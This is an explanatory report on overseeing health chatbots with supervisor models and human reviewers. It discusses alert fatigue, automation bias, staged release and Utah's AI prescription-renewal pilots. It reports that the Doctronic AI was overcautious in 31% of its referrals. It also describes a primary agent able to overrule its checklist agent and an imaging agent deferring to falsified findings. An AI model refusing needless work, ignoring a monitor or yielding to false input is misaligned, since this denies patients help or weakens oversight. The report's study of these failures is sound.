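Clinicians can fail to act on many justified warnings even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In another hospital in the review, clinicians overrode 96.2% of warnings, and 84.5% of those overrides were appropriate. Out of every 1,000 warnings, they overrode 962, about 149 of them wrongly, and accepted 38. Even if all 38 were justified, clinicians acted on only about 20% of justified warnings (38 of 187). A clinic with a chatbot needs to know this response rate, the share of justified alerts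 that someone acts on.

Bedside monitors raise even more alarms. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. About 85% were technical alarms, which usually meant a sensor had come loose or lost its signal. In the two larger departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average.

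Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm less severe ones. They were slower when there were more alarms, but it took another 128 alarms an hour to add one second to the median for the most severe alarms, compared with about five for less severe ones. Staff seem to have reserved their attention for the most severe alarms. However, confirming an alarm shows only that somebody pressed a button, and the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were real.

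It is also hard to tell how much of the problem is alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it. They suggest looking for a lasting fall from baseline in the rate of appropriate responses. If clinicians wrongly override one kind of alert much more often than others, they may be misjudging the danger it warns of rather than tiring of alerts in general. Explaining that danger better might then help more than showing fewer alerts, which could hide real emergencies.

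### When the longer queue helps fewer patients

In the example service with 100,000 conversations a day, the lower threshold produces a queue of 5,425 alerts and the higher one a queue of 1,370. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers act on 70% of the justified alerts in the longer queue and 95% of those in the shorter one.

| Per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Justified alerts | 450 | 375 |
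| Assumed response rate | 70% | 95% |
| Patients helped | 315 | 356 |
| Justified alerts overlooked | 135 | 19 |
| Patients the model never flagged | 50 | 125 |
| Patients left without help | 185 | 144 |

The more sensitive setting now helps 41 fewer patients. To help as many as the higher threshold does, reviewers of the long queue would have to act on about 79% of the justified alerts (356.25 ÷ 450). This break-even rate is always five sixths (375 ÷ 450) of the short queue's response rate, which is 95% here.

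Reviewers' response rates can change which threshold is better. If every justified alert leads to help, a clinic that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm does better with the lower threshold. With the response rates in the table, the lower threshold is worse for any clinic, however it weighs misses against false alarms, because it produces more false alarms and helps fewer patients.

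Hiring more clinicians may not stop the response rate from falling. With 57 clinicians for the long queue and 15 for the short one, each would review just over 90 alerts a shift. But only about one in 12 alerts in the long queue would be justified, compared with more than one in four in the short one. If the clinic lowered the threshold and kept 15 clinicians, each would have about 360 alerts a shift and 80 seconds to review each one.

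Medical studies don't show how far either change would reduce the response rate, so a clinic has to measure its own. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study by Slight and colleagues in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. That suggests the number of alerts matters, but the nurses assessed their own vigilance, and those with more alerts may have had harder shifts in other ways. Ray and colleagues also note that earlier research found no consistent relationship between the number of alerts and the share accepted.

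### Approving by habit

A reviewer can also trust the system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that it can lead people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system didn't flag. A health chatbot's reviewers could approve a bad draft, or skim a dangerous conversation because it arrived without an alert.

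Biro and colleagues tested a nearly identical task in 2025, giving primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages. Some drafts contained errors, and the physicians sent 35% to 45% of these unedited, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

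Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

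Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The second group's averages include three cases without errors, so the faulty suggestions probably lowered scores by more than this in the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, although nobody had to.

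A second randomised study is less conclusive. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians conduct 260 simulated consultations, with or without an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses as they talked. Overall, the physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%).

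When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. The difference could be due to chance. The 38.8% rate shows that people often make the same mistake as a model without being influenced by it, so a reviewer who agrees with the chatbot may simply share its error.

Automation bias may grow after people see a system succeed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment didn't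 include a group without the first ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much they contributed to the bias.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied mostly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more often than incorrect advice. But the paper's own participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting those recommendations less.

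In the Pakistani trial and the mammography experiment, 30% to 50% of the suggestions were wrong once the errors began. If a chatbot is wrong in 2% of conversations, a reviewer reads 49 good conversations for every bad one. Neither study tested errors that rare, but a reviewer who almost never finds an error has even less reason to look closely.

### Similar failures between models

Models can fail one another in similar ways, but there is much less evidence about how often they do.

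A chatbot could ignore its supervisor model's objections. The developers of Polaris deliberately let the primary agent overrule the checklist agent. The primary agent could probably overlook other agents' warnings too, since nothing in the published 2024 design checked its reply against them, but this is an inference from the design, not a measured failure.

Some direct evidence of the opposite mistake, obeying a wrong objection, comes from a related task. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study, tested an AI agent that interprets medical images by giving it false findings after it had stated its own view. The agent had to change its position or defend it, and how readily it gave way depended on the supposed source of the finding. By analogy, a chatbot might delete a correct instruction to call an ambulance because of an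 objection labelled as coming from the safety supervisor, but this is an inference.

A supervisor model might also rely on another layer's reassurance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on a conventional scanning program's assurances. In a health service, the corresponding error would be to approve the antacid reply because an earlier layer had marked the conversation as low-risk. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* also warns that automation bias is a possible risk when one AI system evaluates another.

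#### Filters and raised thresholds

A clinic with too many alerts may add a second model to filter alerts from the first. Such filters already exist for drug warnings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that filters that learn from each prescriber's past responses have proved feasible at single sites. A filter trained on those responses could learn to hide alerts like those that clinicians had wrongly overridden. That risk is an inference, but filters have hidden real cases before, as when Cerebral's word list removed at least four real crises in one month.

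In the illustrative service, suppose a filter removed 80% of the false alarms from the long queue but also 10% of the justified alerts. Reviewers would receive 995 false alarms and 405 justified alerts, about as many in total as with the higher threshold. If they acted on 95% of the justified alerts, they would help 385 patients, more than with either threshold alone. But if the filter removed more than a sixth of the justified alerts, the clinic would do better to drop the filter and use the higher threshold. The clinic should therefore separately measure how many justified alerts the filter removes.

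Raising the alert threshold is a simpler way to shorten the queue, and it can be harmless. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* cites an American study in which hospital staff adjusted the alarm limits for heart rate and breathing by 15%. Alarms that needed no action fell by 43%, with no loss of patient safety.

The inferred danger is that a clinic could raise the alert threshold too far without noticing. A higher threshold usually means fewer alerts, a larger share of them justified, and quicker responses. All the clinic's alert statistics would improve, but it would find the additional missed patients only by sampling unflagged conversations.

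### Measures to protect reviewers' attention

The clinic should start by fixing badly designed alerts, which removes false alarms without raising the alert threshold for other patients. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted nurses to request a suicide assessment. It responded to diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for the current admission, and nurses could not act from the alert itself. A chatbot's supervisor model could make the same mistake if it raised an alert whenever a patient mentioned past depression.

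#### Tiered alerts

Tiered alerts reserve interruptions for the most urgent cases. A nurse might get a phone call about chest pressure, a queue entry about a worsening rash to answer within the hour, and a list of replies that were only unclear to read the next day. Tiers have worked for drug warnings at single sites. The Swedish alarm data also support them, since staff kept confirming the most severe alarms quickly when the total rose. However, those data come from ordinary practice, so they can't show how the same staff would have done without tiers. Tiers fail if too many alerts go into the top tier, or if the supervisor model puts a report of chest pressure in the bottom one.

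Making an alert specific to the patient may also help. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers more slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of these alerts (1,479 of 2,361), far more than the typical 20% for drug interaction alerts. But they accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and acceptance ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. The comparison with other alerts is rough, and higher acceptance isn't always better for the patient.

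#### Planted test cases

A clinic can measure how often reviewers respond to emergencies by adding invented ones to the queue and counting how many they act on. Reasoning, rather than trials, supports doing this with chatbot alerts. The tests give the clinic cases with a known right answer, and reviewers who expect an occasional error may read more carefully. The system should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anyone calls an ambulance, and a test should never delay real alerts of the same urgency.

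A small test can give a misleading response rate. If reviewers act on 19 of 20 planted cases, their true response rate could be as low as 75%, which is below the 79% break-even point in the example. If they act on 57 of 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%. The clinic should also plant some cases among unflagged conversations, because reviewers may pay less attention when there is no alert.

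Some of the planted errors should come with a convincing explanation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the study didn't randomly assign the sources, but a night nurse who reads a well-referenced explanation of heartburn could be similarly persuaded.

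That study also raises doubts about another popular remedy, asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's view. Its physicians recorded their own answers first and still abandoned correct ones. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* it made no significant difference when the AI was wrong, possibly because there were too few such cases. Showing the nurse the patient's message before the chatbot's draft is worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but the clinic shouldn't depend on it.

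#### Queue limits and response times

A cap on the queue prevents the clinic from accepting more alerts than its reviewers can read. In the example, 15 clinicians can review at most 1,440 alerts a day. The higher threshold produces 1,370, so a busy day or one absence would overload them. There is little direct evidence for any particular limit. When the queue reaches its limit, the chatbot should stop accepting new conversations, or at least those on high-risk topics, because discarding further alerts would leave patients in danger without anyone knowing.

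The clinic should record when each alert arrived, when a clinician opened it and when someone contacted the patient. It should check the slowest responses as well as the median, because in the Swedish study half of the less severe alarms were confirmed within 132 seconds, but a quarter took almost 15 minutes or longer. Very short times can also be a warning, since nobody can read and judge a long conversation in four seconds. The clinic can compare each month with a baseline from the first weeks, allowing for changes in workload, as Ray and colleagues propose for response rates.

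#### Authority to stop the service

These measurements are of little use if nobody can act on them at night. Almost all the Swedish staff whom Johansson and colleagues interviewed said that the whole team was responsible for alarms. One physician said that when the nurse was away, the assistant nurse and the physician might both ignore an alarm because each thought it was someone else's problem. A clinic that uses a chatbot should name one person on every shift who can stop it without asking a manager. Otherwise the clinic may blame reviewers for a queue they had no power to limit.

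The evidence for letting the person on duty stop the service is indirect, but the measure takes little effort to set up. The clinic can agree in advance on the conditions for stopping, such as a full queue, an urgent alert that has waited more than five minutes, or a response rate to planted cases below the break-even point. Once the service stops, the chatbot should show new patients emergency instructions and a phone number while the clinicians work through the alerts already in the queue.

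## Releasing the system in stages and getting permission

A clinic can't measure how its reviewers respond to real alerts, or how many errors get past them, until patients are using the chatbot. A staged release limits the danger in the meantime by having clinicians check every decision at first, and fewer once the results are good enough. Utah has written such stages into agreements with companies that use AI to renew prescriptions. Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than answering a question about chest pressure, but Utah had to decide, as any deployer must, how much evidence would justify removing the physician.

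### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic is a US company with a free chatbot for health questions and a paid service for video visits with physicians. State and federal laws normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules so a company can test an AI product under supervision. It did so for Doctronic in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

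The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. Before a renewal, the system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the label and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The waiver covers none of Doctronic's other services, so it would not apply to a chatbot that told a man with chest pressure to take an antacid.

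For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month, also afterwards.

News reports have described these phases differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the first phase as 250 reviews for each class of medication, which would be 2,250 for the nine classes on the list. If the phase instead covers 250 patients in total, and each patient renews one drug, the average is 1.3 patients for each of the 192 drugs, and physicians could finish the phase without reviewing any renewals of some drugs.

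The agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often the AI approves requests and how often physicians agree with it, but no figure has to reach a set level before the next phase begins.

#### Escalation, reporting and liability

The system must send a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement doesn't give those thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can tell that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it back to a physician.

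Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, the rates of agreement with physicians, complaints and a random selection of excerpts. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement doesn't require it to contact every patient later, so the reports might never include a patient who bled internally two months after a renewal and went to another company's hospital.

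Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, and Doctronic is fully responsible for operating and monitoring the service. The company also promises to cover claims against the two state agencies that signed, but not claims against patients, pharmacists or physicians. It has a general duty to have enough money and expertise, but no clause requires insurance. After the first phase, a prescription can carry the name of a physician who has never read it. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline prescribers merely because their names are on the AI's renewals, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient or with other health care providers.

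#### Does a second model check the first?

In its proposal, which forms part of the agreement, Doctronic promises an "LLM as a judge review of all patient interactions" and real-time monitoring for replies that depart from medical guidelines. The agreement doesn't specify whether this supervisor model can hold back a renewal or only audits interactions afterwards. It also doesn't name the supervisor's base model or developer, so readers can't tell whether it is likely to miss the same errors as the model it checks.

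The state doesn't specifically ask for the supervisor model's results either. The supervisor's conditional miss rate would be easiest to measure in the first phase, because a physician is already judging every case.

### Legion Health's narrower terms

Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI, signed a similar 12-month agreement in mid-March 2026. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) lists the drugs the chatbot may renew, mostly antidepressants such as fluoxetine and sertraline. The list excludes antipsychotics, lithium and any drug that needs new lab work before it can be safely renewed.

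This agreement sets fixed triggers for escalation, which Doctronic's mostly lacks. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system must immediately escalate a patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects, who is pregnant, or who asks for a human. Mania belongs on the list because antidepressants can make it worse. TechRepublic reports that the triggers also include worsening symptoms and any mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription.

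"Immediately" may describe only what the software does. TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, plus any weekend in between.

Legion's stages resemble Doctronic's, but with pass marks:

| | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Physician checks before the pharmacy receives the renewal | First 250 patients | First 250 requests |
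| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | More than 98% |
| Physician checks afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed to move on | No figure | More than 99% |
| Continuing checks | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Monthly random samples |

To pass, Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements with physicians in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. Chance still plays a large part in the result. If physicians would agree with a system only 97% of the time in the long run, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage.

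### What a sample without errors proves

Suppose physicians find no harmful error in the first 250 cases. If the system makes a harmful error in a share r of cases, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 cases r is about 1.2%, and for 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same answer.

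| Cases reviewed, none harmful | Highest compatible rate | Harmful cases per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 2,950 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 1,190 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But even after a perfect second stage, a state that hopes to automate renewals for a whole population can't rule out 300 harmful renewals in every 100,000.

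Even these limits assume that the reviewers recognise every harmful error. In the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. If reviewers missed harmful errors at the same rate, finding none in 1,000 cases would be compatible with a harmful error rate of about 0.9%, and finding none in 250 cases with a rate of about 3.6%.

The limits also apply only to cases like those in the sample. If 20 of Doctronic's 1,000 patients took blood thinners and none came to harm, the rate of harm among patients on blood thinners could be as high as 14%. A clinic should therefore set a minimum number of reviews for each dangerous kind of case, as well as a total.

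Monthly samples have a different weakness, which is that they can miss a small number of harmful renewals. If ten renewals in a month are harmful, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample about 65%. Samples are better at revealing a gradual decline over several months, if someone combines the results. A deployer could also have physicians review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and randomly sample the rest.

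#### Agreement is a different measure from harm

Utah's pass marks are based on how often the AI and a physician agree. A physician who asks for a recent blood test before renewing a drug counts as disagreeing with the AI, even though the patient might have been fine without the test. It is worse when the two agree on a harmful decision. If the AI never asks about a patient's new kidney disease, a physician who reads only the AI's notes may also approve the renewal, and the patient gets a drug that has become dangerous. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) makes the related point that agreement in a retrospective review measures compliance with a protocol and doesn't prove that patients avoid harm over time.

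To measure harm, the deployer has to find out what happened to the patients, for example by contacting a random sample after 30 and 90 days and checking for hospital visits. It should do the same for patients whose requests the system refused or escalated, because going without a medicine can also be dangerous.

The length of each stage should depend on the rate of harm the deployer could accept. If that rate is one in 1,000, the stage needs about 3,000 cases with no harmful errors, or about 4,700 with one. If the deployer changes the model, lengthens the drug list or changes the threshold, the system should return to an earlier stage, because the old cases came from a different system.

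### The results so far

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the AI recommended it.

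The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because only the disputed cases got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but not lower it. If two physicians each independently approved 80% of renewals, 96% of renewals would have at least one approval. Both 91% and 97% fall short of the 98% that the state requires of Legion, but Doctronic's agreement has no such requirement.

The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the percentages were published without the number of cases, so their precision cannot be calculated. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, also report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement between clinicians is a reasonable standard for matters of judgement, though automation bias may explain some of their agreement with the AI.

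An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. A physician had to authorise every renewal during this period, so the absence of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the physician together. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought existing safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

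#### Too cautious, or not cautious enough?

The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, said the system had been overly cautious so far, often passing uncontroversial decisions to doctors (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

Boyd's description fits the 31%, but it leaves out the 9% of recommended renewals for which a physician wanted more information. A system can be too cautious with some patients and not cautious enough with others. At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would have held back about 65 of them, which in the later phases would go straight to the pharmacy.

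More than two thirds of the escalations are justified, which is also a good rate by the standards of hospital alerts, so there is little reason to hurry to shorten the queue. The office seems to agree, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes it as saying that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome". Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the 91% figure will no longer apply, and physicians should review another 250 patients' renewals in advance before the company relies on the new setting.

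#### Status in late 2026

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The agreement's initial 12 months ended in October 2026, and it could be extended once, by up to a year. By then the programme had grown beyond Doctronic. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Between them, Nolla and August AI are moving into renewals for chronic diseases and first prescriptions for acne, according to Yesil. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has yet decided that the drug suits the patient.

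### The dispute over the pilot

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. Its main clinical argument was that every renewal requires a new assessment, because a patient's condition, side effects and other drugs may have changed. Without one, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board, told Perrone that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

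The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. They also noted that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state could cancel it at any time. These are good reasons not to stop the first phase. But that phase is meant to lead to an AI renewing prescriptions without a physician, which is what the board objected to, and the officials' argument no longer applies once the phase ends.

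#### How much the AI needs to know

Two weeks later the state examined a more specific criticism, that Doctronic's AI decides without the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that Surescripts shows little more than which prescriptions a patient has filled. A medical record might show failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder. The memorandum also concedes that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is the pilot's purpose.

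The office nevertheless decided not to require a full record. Many renewals in ordinary practice also happen without one, such as when a pharmacist gives a patient an emergency supply or a covering physician works through a list of requests. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. The office also cited an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer them a free video visit, and note the reason if they decline.

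The comparison with ordinary practice is partly fair, since human renewals can be careless too. But the memo again relies on the physician's review in the first phase, and the rule on records would still apply after that review ends. The memo also says the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it recommends that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list, have a recent blood test on file.

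The office did propose several useful restrictions. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients taking any of three drugs that prevent blood clots would have to answer questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal, and a single "yes" would send the case to a physician. These are fixed rules for known dangers, but the office proposed them more than four months after the launch. A clinic can get the same advice before the first patient uses the chatbot by showing its plans to a pharmacist and to critics.

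The memo also exposed a conflict over liability. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic stated in its public terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals in the pilot. In its later slides for the board, the office listed updated terms and the removal of one drug among the improvements. Anyone approving a chatbot should read the terms patients must accept as well as the contract between the institutions.

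#### Outside critics

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), Michelle Mello, who works on health policy and law at Stanford, found meaningful safeguards in the Doctronic agreement. But TechTarget reports that she considered it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for injuries. She was also concerned about "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an approved system with less scrutiny than the original received. Nothing has shown that Doctronic did this, but its plans to add drugs and approve more requests are the kind of change she had in mind.

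Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the call for suspension and warned that supervising physicians could end up approving the AI's output without checking it. It asked for records of when clinicians override the AI, which would help show whether they are reading the cases. Its letter also cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article in which Sara Gerke and colleagues argue that monitoring treatment, adjusting doses and reassessing patients are core medical functions better left to licensed professionals.

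That argument is strongest for drugs that need monitoring and weaker for a vitamin or an allergy tablet. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, criticises Utah for not demanding data on renewals before the launch, and his criticism applies to every drug on the list. Doctronic's published evidence at the time was a study by its own scientists that measured how often its AI and clinicians reached the same diagnosis in 500 telehealth consultations. It did not test whether the AI could recognise a prescription that should not continue. Doctronic could have tested this on past renewal requests without risk to patients.

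### Permission from other authorities

Utah could waive only its own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of medical practice, which the states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. According to Public Citizen, both Mello and Gerke's group argue that systems that prescribe autonomously are probably medical devices.

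An FDA spokesperson told Perrone in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The agency has also signalled a hands-off approach, but not intervening isn't the same as authorising, and a later administration could take a different view. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that helps health care professionals make decisions, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. A chatbot that gives treatment advice directly to patients doesn't qualify. Adding a supervisor model wouldn't change that, because a professional must be able to do the reviewing.

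State law imposes separate requirements. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most state medical and pharmacy laws assume that a licensed human issues a prescription. Illinois' 2025 law on AI in psychotherapy goes further. It bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions and requires them to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. A supervisor model has no licence, so its approval can't satisfy such a rule. Other states are becoming more permissive. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A service that operates in several states needs to check the law where each patient is.

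Utah's agreements don't let a supervisor model replace a physician in any of the required reviews. In Doctronic's third phase, however, physicians will read just 5% to 10% of the renewals. Only software will check the rest before they reach the pharmacist, though nobody has formally approved it as a substitute for a physician.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A supervisor model can help these people by finding the conversations that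 need attention, but it can't serve as one of the human overseers.

Under the EU AI Act, a health chatbot is likely to count as high-risk if it sorts emergency patients by urgency, or if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European hospital that signs a three-year contract now will probably still be using the chatbot when those duties take effect, so the contract should require controls that let a nurse read the chatbot's output, overrule it and stop the chatbot.

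## Assigning clinical responsibility before launch

A contract can give a nurse the power to stop the chatbot without specifying what the nurse, the medical director and the developers are each responsible for. Medicine already has an approach to delegation between people, in which physicians keep certain duties when they hand work to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors in training.

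### What a physician still owes after delegating

Many US states let a nurse practitioner work without a supervising physician, while others require a written agreement between the two. A supervising physician's duties are usually to choose a competent person, tell them what they may do and when to call, be reachable, and review some of their work. A physician who does all this with reasonable care is not normally at fault for every mistake that person makes, though the employer may still have to pay for it.

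Supervisors give trainees more freedom as the trainees improve. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits US training programmes, distinguishes between direct supervision (the physician is present or watching), indirect supervision (the physician is available) and oversight (the physician reviews the work afterwards). Utah's stages for Doctronic also move from closer to looser supervision.

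A supervisor model is easier to test before launch than a nurse practitioner is before hiring, because the clinic can run the model on thousands of conversations and count the errors it misses. But a state board has checked the nurse practitioner's training and can discipline them, while no board keeps records on supervisor models. A clinic may never learn that another clinic dropped the same product after it missed a heart attack. A supervisor model can also change more in a few months than a nurse practitioner is likely to. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that an AI agent the FDA approves in January might work quite differently by July. The clinic therefore has to choose again after every significant update.

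A practice agreement lists the drugs a nurse practitioner may prescribe and the symptoms that require a call to a physician. A supervisor model's prompt, fixed triggers and threshold do the same job in principle, but the model may apply a bad instruction without questioning it. A nurse practitioner told to treat discomfort after meals as heartburn would probably ask whether that included a 58-year-old with pressure in his chest, and could lose their licence for following a dangerous order. The vendor may also have written the model's instructions and refuse to show them to the clinic, in which case no physician there can sensibly be responsible for them.

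A physician can take calls from a handful of colleagues, and some states limit how many a physician may supervise. In the illustrative service with 100,000 conversations a day, the higher threshold produces 1,370 alerts a day, so the clinic needs a staffed shift rather than a physician on call. The staff still would not learn about the 125 patients a day whom the model misses.

The analogy is weakest for review. A transcript is more complete than a nurse practitioner's note, but the nurse practitioner has seen the patient, so the physician can ask the next morning whether he looked grey or kept rubbing his arm. The physician can't do that for the man who wrote to the chatbot, because nobody saw him. Reviewing even 5% of the conversations would mean reading 5,000 a day, which would take about 417 hours at five minutes each.

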